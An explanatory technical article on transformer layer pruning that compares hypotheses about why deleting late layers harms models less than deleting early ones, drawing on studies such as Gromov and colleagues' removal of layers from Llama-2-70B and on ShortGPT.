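# Why removing early and late transformer layers has different effects, and whether the final layers mainly decode

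## How a transformer's layers work and what it means to remove one

A large language model is a neural network that reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Almost all are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar stages called layers, commonly 30 to 80 of them. Deleting one of the earliest layers from a trained model usually wrecks it, but many of the late layers (roughly the last third to half of the stack) can be deleted with little effect on scores on some tests. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed up to about half the layers of one large model before its question-answering scores collapsed. They advise against ever removing the final layer.

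A natural guess is that early layers work out what the text means and late layers put the result into words. To judge this, we need to know what a layer does to the numbers passing through it and what the experimenter did, because "removing layers" can mean several quite different operations.

### From text to probabilities

A tokenizer, a small separate program, cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Qwen3-8B, the open model that *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses for most of its tests, has a vocabulary of 151,936 entries. The model then looks up each token's row in an embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary entry. Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands long in large ones.

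From there, the network keeps one vector for each token position, and every layer adds something to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. No layer overwrites it, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

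Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer carries information between positions. It takes a weighted mixture of the representations at the current and earlier positions and adds the result at the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, a small neural network, then processes each position separately. Some models, including the Pythia family that many researchers use for experiments, instead run the two sublayers in parallel on the same input.

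At the top, a final matrix called the unembedding turns the last residual vector into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j))

where z(i) is the logit of token i. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that because the last residual vector is a sum, the logits are a sum too, so every sublayer makes its own direct contribution to the score of every word. An early layer can push a word up directly, without any late layer "decoding" it.

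To write text, a program picks one token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the network again. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.

In pre-layer normalisation, each sublayer works on a copy of the residual vector rescaled to a standard size. The vector itself is not rescaled and tends to grow with depth. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) describes this as the default in modern language models and lists GPT-3, PaLM and LLaMA as examples. A few model families, such as Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, also normalise each sublayer's output, according to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025).

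### Why a network can survive a missing layer

Write x(l) for the residual stream as it enters layer l, and f for what that layer computes from it, attention and MLP together. Each layer has its own weights, so f differs from layer to layer. The update is

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l))

and unrolling it over all L layers gives

x(L) = x(0) + f(x(0)) + f(x(1)) + … + f(x(L−1)).

Removing layer l means setting x(l+1) = x(l). The next layer still receives the stream in the right format and length, with everything the earlier layers added. The stream is a long sum, and the removal drops one term from it. Gromov and colleagues note that if the terms were independent of one another, losing one might barely change the output of a network with many layers.

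They are not independent, since each layer computes its term from the total so far. A network of two layers is enough to see the consequence. Call the layers' functions f and g. The intact output is

x(0) + f(x(0)) + g(x(0) + f(x(0))).

Removing the second layer leaves x(0) + f(x(0)), which lacks the g term but is otherwise unchanged. Removing the first layer leaves x(0) + g(x(0)), which lacks the f term and also has an altered g term, because g now receives an input unlike any it had in training. In an 80-layer network, removing the first layer changes the input to the other 79, while removing the last changes the input to none. Gromov and colleagues therefore expected that deleting a shallow layer should do much more harm than deleting a deep one, and that deleting a layer should do little harm when its output closely resembles its input. Neither expectation is about meaning or words. Removing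 a late layer would still do substantial harm if its own term were large.

The additive design greatly affects what happens when a layer is removed. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers from two kinds of trained image-recognition network. In VGG, where each layer replaces its input instead of adding to it, losing any one layer reduced accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 54 blocks, losing one made no noticeable difference, except for a modest effect at the few blocks that shrink the image. Veit and colleagues suggest this is because data can either go through or bypass each block, so n blocks make 2^n paths from input to output, and deleting one block removes half of them. With ten of the 54 blocks deleted, 2^44 paths remained and the error rate was around 0.2.

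Path counting explains why a network can tolerate losing a block, but not why early and late blocks differ, since deleting any block removes exactly half the paths. The difference also appears in transformers. When *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion experiment on a transformer, without retraining, only the very first layer proved crucial.

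Some of the newest models depart from the simple update equation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them at every layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most existing tools for studying transformers assume a single stream. The *LLM Architecture Gallery* records that GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, runs layers 27 to 54 twice, so its 78 layers make 106 steps. Deleting one of those middle layers would remove two steps. Nearly all removal experiments so far have used models without these changes.

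### Ways of taking something out

The simplest intervention is to skip one layer, measure the damage, restore the layer and repeat with the next. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, did this for every layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models, and Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, did it in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. Neither group retrained the models afterwards. This method measures the effect of removing each layer alone, but the damage from removing several layers at once is not simply the sum of those effects. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, call single-layer removals "diagnostic rather than predictive" for that reason.

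People who want a smaller model remove many layers together, usually a consecutive block. Gromov and colleagues either chose the block whose input and output point in the most similar directions or removed the deepest layers except the final one. The cut creates a mismatch because the layer above it now receives a vector from much further down. They repaired this with a short fine-tuning run, which they call healing, on 164 or 328 million tokens of ordinary web text. They used QLoRA, which stores the model's weights at low precision and trains only a small set of added weights. Shrestha and colleagues also heal their models, mainly on answers that the intact model wrote.

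A pruned model's performance before healing shows how much the trained network depended on the missing layers. Healing lets the remaining layers adapt, so performance afterwards shows whether they can take over with a little more training, which is a weaker test of what the missing layers used to do. The amount of healing matters too. Shrestha and colleagues also examined Minitron, a published model that was cut to half its original depth and then trained on about 94 billion tokens, several hundred times as many as Gromov and colleagues used. That much training could teach the model a good deal that is new.

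Removing every layer above a certain depth differs from removing a block in the middle because it also removes the final layer. The output stage must then work directly on a middle layer's vector. The logit lens uses the model's own unembedding for this, without healing, and shows which tokens the residual stream already makes most likely at that depth. When the desired output isn't text, a different output stage replaces the unembedding, and experiments differ in whether they retrain the remaining layers.

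Lad and colleagues also swapped neighbouring layers without removing either, running layer l+1 before layer l, again without healing, to test how much their order matters. In other tests they removed only the attention or only the MLP sublayer, which the additive design makes just as easy as removing both. The MLP sublayer is much larger. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) reduced Mistral-7B from 7.1 to 6.8 billion weights by removing eight attention sublayers, and to 5.7 billion by removing eight MLP sublayers instead.

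Another option is to keep every layer and set individual weights to zero throughout the network. Wen and colleagues did this without retraining, using a method called WANDA, which ranks weights by their size and by how active their inputs are. Their study isn't directly about depth, but it clearly shows how two tests of the same damaged model can disagree.

### Measuring the damage

Next-token loss is the measure closest to the model's training. It is the average of −log p over the positions in a real text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model guessing uniformly over 151,936 tokens would have a perplexity of 151,936 and a loss of about 11.9. To compare models with different vocabularies, Gromov and colleagues divide the loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size, so that uniform guessing always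 scores 1.

Two other measures compare the damaged model with the intact one and need no right answer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

Σ p(i) log (p(i) / q(i))

with p the intact model's probabilities and q the damaged model's. It is zero when the two agree everywhere and grows as q takes probability away from tokens that p favoured. Top-1 agreement is cruder. It counts how often both models rank the same token first, so it misses every change below first place, and it treats a switch between near-synonyms as a full disagreement.

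Other tests measure whether the model can do something useful. In multiple-choice scoring, the experimenter computes the likelihood the model assigns to each listed answer, or just to the letters A to D, and takes the highest as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write anything. Guessing at random among four options scores 25% on average. In open generation, the model writes the answer token by token without being given any options, and each token it produces becomes part of its input.

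Whether a model is scored by likelihood or by generation can change the apparent role of a layer. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed layers from two models and scored them on the MMLU exam both ways. Nearly all the harm under likelihood scoring came from removing the earliest layers, but removing middle and deep layers also did harm when the models had to generate their answers.

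### A right answer in third place

Wen and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model answered "Around 1427". After the researchers zeroed many of its weights, greedy decoding produced "the 15th century", which their scoring counts as wrong even though 1427 is in the 15th century. The first token of the expected answer had fallen from first to third in the model's ranking of next tokens. In the multiple-choice version, the damaged model still picked the right option.

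Made-up probabilities for the first token show how both results can be true. For simplicity, suppose the multiple-choice test scores only the first token of each option.

| First token | Intact model | Damaged model | Among the four options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Around" (correct) | 0.40 | 0.18 | yes |
| "the" | 0.25 | 0.30 | no |
| "In" | 0.15 | 0.22 | no |
| each of three wrong options | 0.01 | 0.02 | yes |

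The rest of the probability is spread thinly over the remaining vocabulary. Greedy decoding picks the most likely of all 151,936 tokens, which in the damaged model is "the". The multiple-choice test compares only four tokens, and the two that overtook "Around" are not among them, so "Around" still ranks first and is nine times as likely as each of the other options. The loss on "Around" rises from 0.92 to 1.71, but this increase doesn't show which test the model will fail.

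The slip in the real data is typically about this small. Among questions that the damaged model could still recognise but no longer answer, Wen and colleagues found a median rank of 3.5 for the first token of the right answer. But greedy decoding selects only the top-ranked token, and the loop compounds the error by adding that token to the input. After "the", "15th century" is a natural way to continue, and the model never gets to the date.

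## The decoding hypothesis, its rivals and what each predicts

The damaged model in the Azores example still ranked the right answer above the wrong ones but could no longer write it. Wen and colleagues zeroed weights at every depth, so their example can't show which layers put an answer into words. The decoding hypothesis is that the residual stream already holds the substance of the answer by some middle depth, and that the late layers mainly convert it into a probability distribution over the next token.

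The network computes every vector from the embeddings of the prompt, so those embeddings contain all the information the answer depends on. Whether a layer's output "already holds" the answer must therefore also depend on how easily the answer can be read from it, which changes with depth. Testing the hypothesis requires specifying a reader of limited power, such as a single trained matrix, because a very powerful reader could do the missing layers' work itself and make a half-finished representation look finished.

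"Convert" is also imprecise. Once the model has reached the answer 1427, it still has to select "Around 1427" or "In 1427" and then produce the tokens in order. The ordering is clearly conversion. The choice between "Around" and "In" is mostly wording, though "Around" also expresses some doubt about the date. A workable rule is to count as conversion anything that could change without changing the answer, including phrasing, spelling and the choice of language.

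### Where the idea comes from

*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) credits Elhage and colleagues (2022) with the idea that early layers "detokenize", or join fragments of words into meaningful units. Elhage and colleagues were testing whether softmax linear units, a replacement for the usual activation function in the MLP sublayers, would make single neurons easier to interpret. When they looked at the text that made particular neurons fire, they found an early neuron that responded to the token "ing" when it completed the word "Trending". A middle-layer neuron responded to numbers only when they counted people. A neuron in the last layer fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, as if the network already represented the word "stragglers" and was outputting it one token at a time.

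From such cases they sketched a rough layout in which early layers turn tokens into concepts, middle layers handle more abstract ideas, and late layers turn concepts back into tokens. They called all of this very preliminary, and their claim about what many neurons tend to do is weaker than a claim about what late layers mainly do. If late layers only spelled out long words, they would have little to do on ordinary text, because a model with a large vocabulary represents most common words as single tokens. The hypothesis can account for a third or half of the network only if conversion is meant in the broader sense.

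*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) described an earlier version of this idea. It found that as depth increases, language models lose information about the input token and build up information about the output token. In the encoder of a translation system, which doesn't predict tokens, only the encoding stage is visible. This contrast suggests that the late phase exists because the network has to predict tokens.

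Several recent papers build on the decoding hypothesis or assume it. In the third of the four stages that Lad and colleagues propose, the model converts semantic features into next-token predictions. *Encode, Think, Decode* (Koishekenov, Lipani and Cancedda, 2025) builds the division between stages into training by teaching a model to run a small group of middle layers repeatedly when it reasons. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), a study of random vectors added to prompts, omits the last two layers from its attention maps on the grounds that late layers act as a "progressive linear readout", though its main claim doesn't depend on the omission. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) attributes the final layer's odd behaviour to "next-token-prediction reshaping". Both 2026 papers support these descriptions of late layers by citing earlier work.

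Versions of the decoding hypothesis differ on where decoding starts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, gives the narrowest recent version. It divides the network into "sensory", "workspace" and "motor" layers. The workspace begins about a third of the way up, carries concepts that the model can reason with, and ends shortly before the output. Only the last few layers drive the next token. Decoding can explain why deleting layers does little harm only if it takes up most of the deleted layers. If that division is right, decoding can't explain why half of an 80-layer stack is dispensable, because most of the deleted layers would be workspace layers.

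### Why cheap deletion is a puzzle

If the late layers only decode the model's internal representations into words, a model without them should produce gibberish, however good those representations are. At face value, then, the finding that removing late layers does little damage is evidence against the decoding hypothesis, although people often cite it as support. Anyone who uses the hypothesis to explain this finding has to add a reason why the model could do without its decoder, and there seem to be three candidates.

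If someone attaches a new output stage to a middle layer and trains it to sort documents into categories, the output isn't text, so the layers that would have turned the representation into words are not needed.

Another possibility is that the rest of the network can take over the conversion. Gromov and colleagues keep the final layer and the unembedding. Healing leaves the unembedding unchanged but lets the remaining layers adapt to the cut. A takeover is plausible because the unembedding reads a sum to which every layer contributes directly. But if the remaining layers can do the whole conversion after a little training, the decoding hypothesis becomes harder to defend, because it is harder to see why the intact model would use thirty more layers for it. A defender could answer that training had no reason to use fewer layers, and that each of the thirty slightly improves a conversion that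 is roughly complete early on.

The last is that multiple-choice tests don't require the model to generate text. The right option only has to score higher than the other three, however distorted the rest of the distribution has become.

An experimenter can test the hypothesis by creating conditions where these reasons don't apply. The decoding hypothesis predicts severe damage when a model has to write open-ended text without its late layers and without retraining to help the remaining layers adapt. If the text came out fine, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

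### Damage that spreads upward

The propagation account attributes the difference between early and late removal to the number of layers that follow the removed one, without assigning any layer a particular job. In a 32-layer model, removing layer 2 changes the input of the 30 layers after it, while removing layer 30 changes the input of only two. In general, removing layer l from a stack of L changes the input of L − l layers. Gromov and colleagues describe this as a cascade.

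The damage from removing a layer depends on what the later layers do with the altered input, as well as on how many of them there are. If each layer enlarges an error by 5%, an error of size 1 that enters after layer 2 grows to 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3, by the top of the network, while the same error entering after layer 30 grows only to 1.1. If each layer instead shrinks the error by 5%, the early error fades to 0.21 and the late one only to 0.90, so the early layer would be safer to remove. Shrinking is plausible, since Lad and colleagues point to earlier work on self-repair, in which later layers compensate for mistakes made in earlier ones. The propagation account therefore also has to assume that layers mostly pass errors on or enlarge them.

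Under that assumption, the account predicts that the damage from removing a layer declines fairly smoothly from the first layer to the last. It gives no reason to expect a sudden change midway. Removing the final layer should do the least damage, because no layer comes after it.

### Late updates too small to matter

The weak-update account holds that the effect of removing a layer depends on how much the layer changes its input. Removing a layer close to the identity mapping, which returns its input unchanged, barely affects the model's performance, whatever the purpose of the layer's small update.

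A simple argument for expecting this of late layers is that the stream grows as layers add to it. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) models the layers' outputs as independent random vectors of length 1. After L layers, the squared length of their sum is then L on average, so the stream's length grows roughly as √L. After four layers the stream has length 2, and the fifth layer adds a vector half as long. After 31 layers the stream's length is about 5.6, and the 32nd layer adds a vector only 18% as long. To overwrite the stream's contents, the 32nd layer would need an output more than five times its modeled length.

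A model could learn to compensate by giving its late layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that most training uses weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights towards zero and so discourages this. Sun and colleagues (2025) proved the stronger result that the deeper layers of a very deep pre-normalised model approach the identity if the variance of the residual stream grows exponentially with depth. They call the general problem the curse of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) restates the result. The proof assumes that inputs and weights are independent and Gaussian, which may not hold after training.

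If normalisation causes the weakness, then changing it should cure it. Sun and colleagues proposed LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input of each sublayer in layer l by the square root of l:

LN_l(x) = LayerNorm(x) / √l

*IMU-1* (2026) describes the formula's aim as letting deeper layers have a proportional effect on the output, and *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) likewise gives its purpose as greater use of the later layers. The formula shrinks late layers the most, but it is also meant to keep the stream from growing so large. In the random-vector model, the shrinking outweighs the slower growth. If the outputs shrink along with the inputs, the 32nd layer's contribution falls from 18% of the stream's length to about 9%. So the remedy can work only if the model learns to make better use of the late layers when trained with the new formula. An experimenter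 who tries it should check that the late updates became stronger before drawing any conclusion about the weak-update account.

Another weakness of this account is that a small update can still have a large effect on the output if it points in the right direction. When two tokens have nearly equal logits, a tiny addition to the residual stream can decide which one the model writes. Removing a layer that makes small updates will probably do little harm, but this isn't guaranteed for tasks that depend on such close choices.

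### Late layers that work on harder problems

On the late-computation account, late layers do substantial computation, and removing them appears to do little harm because the usual tests rarely require that computation. Gromov and colleagues reach a similar view, suggesting that shallow layers store and retrieve knowledge while deeper layers are important for "higher-level computations such as mathematical reasoning". A test that mostly measures recall of stored facts would not detect the loss of those computations.

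The order of the layers gives some reason to expect this. Suppose a question asks for the capital of the country where a certain river rises. The model must find the country before it can look up the capital. Within a single pass, a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the second lookup must happen in a later layer than the first. Csordás and colleagues base a test on the same reasoning. If models compose their answers in this way, longer chains of steps should extend into later layers. A model that writes out its intermediate steps can avoid the limit, because each written token is fed back in at the first layer.

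This explanation of why layers can be removed with little loss is a little too easy to defend, because its defenders can reply that any test showing no loss was too simple. It is useful only if they name the tasks that will suffer before anyone runs the experiment. Those tasks should otherwise resemble the easy ones, which is hard to arrange. Mathematics tests usually require a long written solution, while tests of factual knowledge often offer a list of options. If a model without its late layers fails the mathematics test and passes the factual one, it may have lost its ability to reason or its ability to write a long solution.

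### The predictions side by side

The table lists the result each account predicts, assuming it is the whole explanation. The predictions are for removing late layers unless otherwise noted.

| Test | Decoding | Propagation | Weak update | Late computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading out something other than words from a middle layer | Little loss, even where text output suffers badly | Little loss, for text and non-text alike | Little loss, for text and non-text alike | Loss on tasks that need several steps, whatever the output |
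| Recognising an answer against generating it | Generation fails first, even on easy questions | No gap beyond errors that compound as the text grows | Small losses in both | Hard questions suffer in both formats |
| Arithmetic, judged on the first token | A simple reader still finds the answer in the middle layers | No special harm to arithmetic | Little harm | Arithmetic suffers more than recall, and a simple reader can't recover it |
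| Effect on other token positions | Little, with a sharp drop at the depth where conversion begins | Fades smoothly with depth | Small at every position, including the current one | Clear wherever later text reuses a result |
| Removing the final layer alone | Costly for text | The cheapest removal of all | Cheap, unless this layer's update is unusually large | Costly only on hard tasks |
| Training with normalisation that strengthens late updates | Late layers still mostly convert | Early layers still cost more to remove | Late layers become costly to remove | Hard tasks improve most |
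| Training with a larger output matrix | Late layers have less converting to do | No change | No change | No change |

Worse performance on generation than on recognition does not by itself show that the final layers mainly decode. Generation feeds each mistake back into the input, so damage anywhere in the network can cause this gap, as it did in the Azores example. To support decoding in particular, the gap has to be wider after removing late layers than after removing early ones, when both removals harm recognition equally.

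Scoring arithmetic only on the first token of the answer avoids the feedback problem. If the whole answer fits in that token, the model still has to calculate, but there is no later text to go wrong. A factual question with an equally short answer makes a good comparison. Both answers need the same amount of wording, so a larger drop in accuracy on the sum would point to lost computation.

Attention in a given layer reads the streams of earlier tokens at that same depth. What layer 30 of 32 writes at one token can therefore reach later tokens only through the attention in layers 31 and 32, so every hypothesis predicts that late layers will have less influence in the test on other positions. How the influence declines with depth is more informative than whether it declines. Csordás and colleagues contrast refining the distribution for the current token with computing partial results that other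 tokens can reuse. Only the first is decoding, but late layers could also do further computation that serves the current token alone, and a weak effect on later tokens doesn't rule that out.

Propagation predicts little damage from removing the final layer, because no other layer's input changes, while decoding predicts serious damage. Any serious damage must therefore come from losing the layer's own contribution, which would fit decoding. However, this would show only that the final layer matters for text, and the twenty layers below it might be doing something else.

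Enlarging the output matrix tests whether late layers mainly decode. The unembedding only multiplies the last residual vector by a fixed matrix, so the layers before it must put that vector into a form it can use. If late layers mainly do this, a more capable output stage should take over part of their job, and removing them should damage the model's text less. The other accounts give no reason to expect this reduction in damage.

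### Which accounts can be true together

The propagation account concerns how removing a layer changes the input to later layers. The weak-update account concerns how much the removed layer itself contributes, while the decoding and late-computation accounts concern what that contribution does. Propagation can therefore be true alongside any of the others, and it probably explains at least part of the difference between removing early and late layers in any network whose layers feed one another.

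Weak updates are also compatible with decoding. Late layers might convert the representation into words through many small adjustments, none of them essential. Weak updates are harder to reconcile with late computation, because a layer close to the identity can't do much reasoning. Both could still hold if the layer does little on most text and a lot on a few hard problems. Csordás and colleagues allow for this by recording a layer's largest effect across prompts, since an average could hide a layer that matters on only a few of them.

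The claims that late layers decode and that they compute conflict only when they concern the same layers working on the same input. A 32-layer model might use its first 28 layers for reasoning and its last four for decoding. Removing layers 17 to 31 would then take away 12 of the 28 reasoning layers and three of the four decoding layers, but scores on a multiple-choice test of simple facts might not reflect either loss.

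## Removing the deepest half of Llama-2-70B

The best-known evidence that late layers are dispensable comes mostly from multiple-choice tests. Gromov and colleagues (ICLR 2025) removed layers from seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. The largest, Llama-2-70B, has 80 layers. Their main test was MMLU, an exam with four-option questions in 57 subjects. They chose which layers to remove by measuring only how far each block of layers turns the residual stream, without using exam scores.

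### Choosing a block by its angle

To remove n consecutive layers, they consider every possible starting layer l and compare the stream entering the block, x(l), with the stream leaving it, x(l+n). Their measure is the angular distance

d = (1/π) · arccos( x(l) · x(l+n) / (‖x(l)‖ ‖x(l+n)‖) )

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so d is that angle divided by 180 degrees. d is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for vectors at right angles. Gromov and colleagues measure it at the last token of each text, the only position whose vector depends on the whole text, and average over 10,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web pages. They remove the block with the smallest average distance.

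Suppose a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream. If the stream also has length 1, the sum points 45 degrees away from it, and the angular distance is 45/180 = 0.25. If the stream has length 10, the angle is arctan(1/10), or about 5.7 degrees, and the distance is 0.03. The layer's output is equally large in both cases, but the layer looks more dispensable in the second because the distance is about eight times smaller.

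Because the stream usually grows with depth, late layers and blocks of layers tend to have small distances even if their outputs are as large as those of early ones. If the outputs were random vectors of equal length, as in the earlier simple model, the cosine between the stream at the start and end of a block of n layers would be √(l/(l+n)), where l is the number of layers before the block. A 40-layer block starting after layer 4 would turn the stream by about 72 degrees (a distance of 0.40), while one starting after layer 40 would turn it by only 45 degrees (0.25).

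In the real models, the smallest distances were indeed among the deeper layers. But blocks that included the final layer usually had the largest or nearly the largest distances, whereas with random vectors the deepest block would have the smallest. The final layer evidently turns the stream much more than its position would suggest, which is why Gromov and colleagues advise against removing it. Unusually, the Qwen models also had some groups of very similar layers early in the stack.

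### The cut and the repair

After the cut, layer l+n receives the vector that layer l used to receive. During healing, QLoRA trains added weights that act as corrections to the matrices of the MLP sublayers. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a correction of rank 8 (the rank used for Llama-2-70B) has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

Healing took 5,000 steps of 16 passages each. Passages were 2,048 tokens long for the smaller models and 4,096 for the larger ones, which gives the totals of 164 and 328 million tokens. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) puts Llama 2's original training at more than 2 trillion tokens, so healing used less than one six-thousandth as much text.

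### A flat exam score and a rising loss

As Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly level and then dropped abruptly to about 25%, the score expected from guessing. The point at which accuracy dropped varied a lot between models.

| Models | Share of layers removed when MMLU collapses |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B) | about 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | about 35% |
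| Phi-2 | about 25% |
| Qwen (7B and 14B) | about 20% |

Healing raised the MMLU scores only modestly and moved the collapse to slightly larger cuts. Scores stayed flat over most of the same range without it, so the remaining layers could choose the right option with their original weights. Healing made more difference on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

In the healed models, next-token loss rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, with no jump at the point where MMLU scores collapsed. For Llama-2-70B, the slow rise continued until at least 80% of the layers were gone. Without healing, the loss jumped to the level of guessing at roughly the point where the exam scores collapsed.

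A healed model with 60% of its layers missing can predict web text fairly well and still fail the exam completely. Losing only the decoder should have nearly the opposite effect, leaving the network with the answers but unable to express them. Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing removes the jump in the loss but not the drop in exam scores. A plausible reason is that web text depends largely on grammar and common phrases, which a shallow network can relearn quickly, whereas a few hundred million tokens of web pages won't restore lost knowledge of the exam's 57 subjects.

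### Reasoning or writing

If late layers contribute to next-token prediction but not to MMLU, they should matter for some other task. Gromov and colleagues considered whether the layers help with reasoning, or whether they matter when the model has to write many tokens before it answers. They tested pruned versions of Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, which consists of school math problems, and on HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. They also ran MMLU with chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

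| | Model picks an option | Model writes its reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly knowledge | MMLU: flat, then collapses | MMLU with chain of thought: flat at first |
| Mostly reasoning | HellaSwag: falls at once | GSM8K: falls at once |

The type of task seems to matter more than the format, which favours the late-computation account. Gromov and colleagues call this initial evidence, and there is reason to be careful with it, because the intact model scored only about 43% on MMLU with chain of thought, against 69% without. Writing out its reasoning already lowered the model's score, so the flat curve shows that a poor score didn't get worse as layers were removed, which isn't quite the same as showing that the pruned model can still write good long answers.

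HellaSwag is also an awkward test of reasoning, because a model that has become slightly worse at predicting ordinary words can lose points without reasoning any worse. Its options are whole phrases, and the standard software scores each one by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. On MMLU, the model usually only has to rank four letters. A defender of the decoding hypothesis could therefore cite the drop in HellaSwag scores as support.

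The immediate fall may also depend on which layers are removed. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on Llama-3-8B in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*. They removed one layer at a time, each time choosing the layer whose removal least reduced accuracy on the task's own training questions. HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75% with 22% of the layers gone, compared with about 79% for the intact model, and GSM8K accuracy barely changed after two removals. When they chose layers by angle, as Gromov and colleagues had, both scores dropped, GSM8K more sharply. Mathematics was more sensitive to layer removal than the other tasks under either method. So a model can do without some of its layers on a reasoning test, but the layers with the smallest angles are not always the best ones to remove.

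### Cutting just below the final layer

Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that needs no measurements. They removed the n layers just before the final layer. Without healing, MMLU and BoolQ accuracy soon fell towards chance, and the loss rose steeply after even small cuts. With healing, this method performed nearly as well as the one that uses measurements, with similar accuracy curves and almost identical loss curves.

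The result before healing is a problem for the propagation account. Removing a block just below the final layer can change the input of only one later layer, so it should do less damage than removing an equally long block lower down, but it did more. Propagation fits the early layers better, since on Llama-2-7B removing shallow layers hurt MMLU much more than removing the block with the smallest angle. Near the top, though, what the missing layers contribute must matter more than how many layers follow them. This would fit a narrow version of the decoding hypothesis, in which the last few layers drive the next token. It would also fit the weak-update account if those layers change the stream's direction more than the ones beneath them.

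Gromov and colleagues take the recovery as strong evidence that healing repairs the mismatch at the cut and doesn't teach the model new knowledge. Other researchers have found repairs that need even less computation. *ReplaceMe* (2025) replaces the missing blocks with a single linear map, estimated from a small set of texts without further training. In *PCC*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that about 0.5% of the stream's entries change far more than the rest across a removed block. In Llama-2-7B that is about 20 entries out of 4,096, and across layers 23 to 29 they varied 37 times as much as the average entry. Fitting a scale and an offset for each takes a few minutes on one graphics card. This correction reduced perplexity by 41% on average when the missing layers were consecutive, but by less than 4% when they were scattered.

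Rescaling and shifting 20 numbers can hardly choose words, so if it removes this much of the damage, some of the harm to text comes from a few badly scaled entries at the cut. Perplexity measured straight after the cut then exaggerates what the missing layers did, and the failure of the crude recipe is weaker evidence that those layers mainly decode than it first appears.

After healing, the loss is close to its original level, so the remaining layers can clearly relearn most of next-token prediction on web text with little training. But this recovery is only weak evidence about what the missing layers used to do. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B's layers and fine-tuned, removing random layers worked about as well as removing carefully chosen ones. They reported each model's best result over up to ten passes through the training data, chosen on the test set,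 which probably inflated every method's score. If healing compensates for the loss of almost any quarter of the network, its success with late layers is not evidence that late layers are special. The choice of layers did matter when they removed half of them. The models kept 42% of the possible margin over guessing when layers were chosen by accuracy, 31% when chosen by cosine and 21% when chosen at random.

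### ShortGPT and the layers it leaves in place

Men and colleagues reached a similar result independently, shortly before Gromov and colleagues posted theirs. They rank layers one at a time by a score called Block Influence:

BI(l) = 1 − average of cos( x(l), x(l+1) )

where the average runs over all token positions in a sample of text. A layer that turns the stream by 45 degrees has a Block Influence of 0.29, and one that turns it by 5.7 degrees has 0.005. They delete the layers with the lowest scores and, in their main experiments, do no healing.

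In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, the nine lowest were layers 21 to 29. Deleting them lowered MMLU accuracy only from 45.4% to 44.0%. In a version of the same model stored at lower precision, deleting the same number of layers made it much worse at predicting text, raising perplexity from 8 to 41, but its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions stayed at about 43%.

The method left layers 30 and 31 of Llama-2-7B in place. In the 40-layer Llama-2-13B, it removed layers 26 to 35 and left the last four. These experiments therefore test only the broad version of the decoding hypothesis, in which conversion takes up the last third or half of the network, because the narrow version's decoder is still there. The results are mixed. On XSum, where the model writes a one-sentence summary of an article, the shortened 7B model's score fell from 19.4 to 0.7. The 13B model, missing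 a quarter of its layers and without any healing, fell only from 23.5 to 17.6. If layers 26 to 35 did most of the conversion into words, it is hard to see how the model could still have written passable summaries.

Even the smaller model's collapse is not clear-cut. In *SimDiff*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran the method on Llama-2-7B and got an XSum score of 10.1. They removed a quarter of the layers, one layer fewer than Men and colleagues, and used different text to rank them. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate as the model generates text and that larger models are less affected, but they did not test this explanation.

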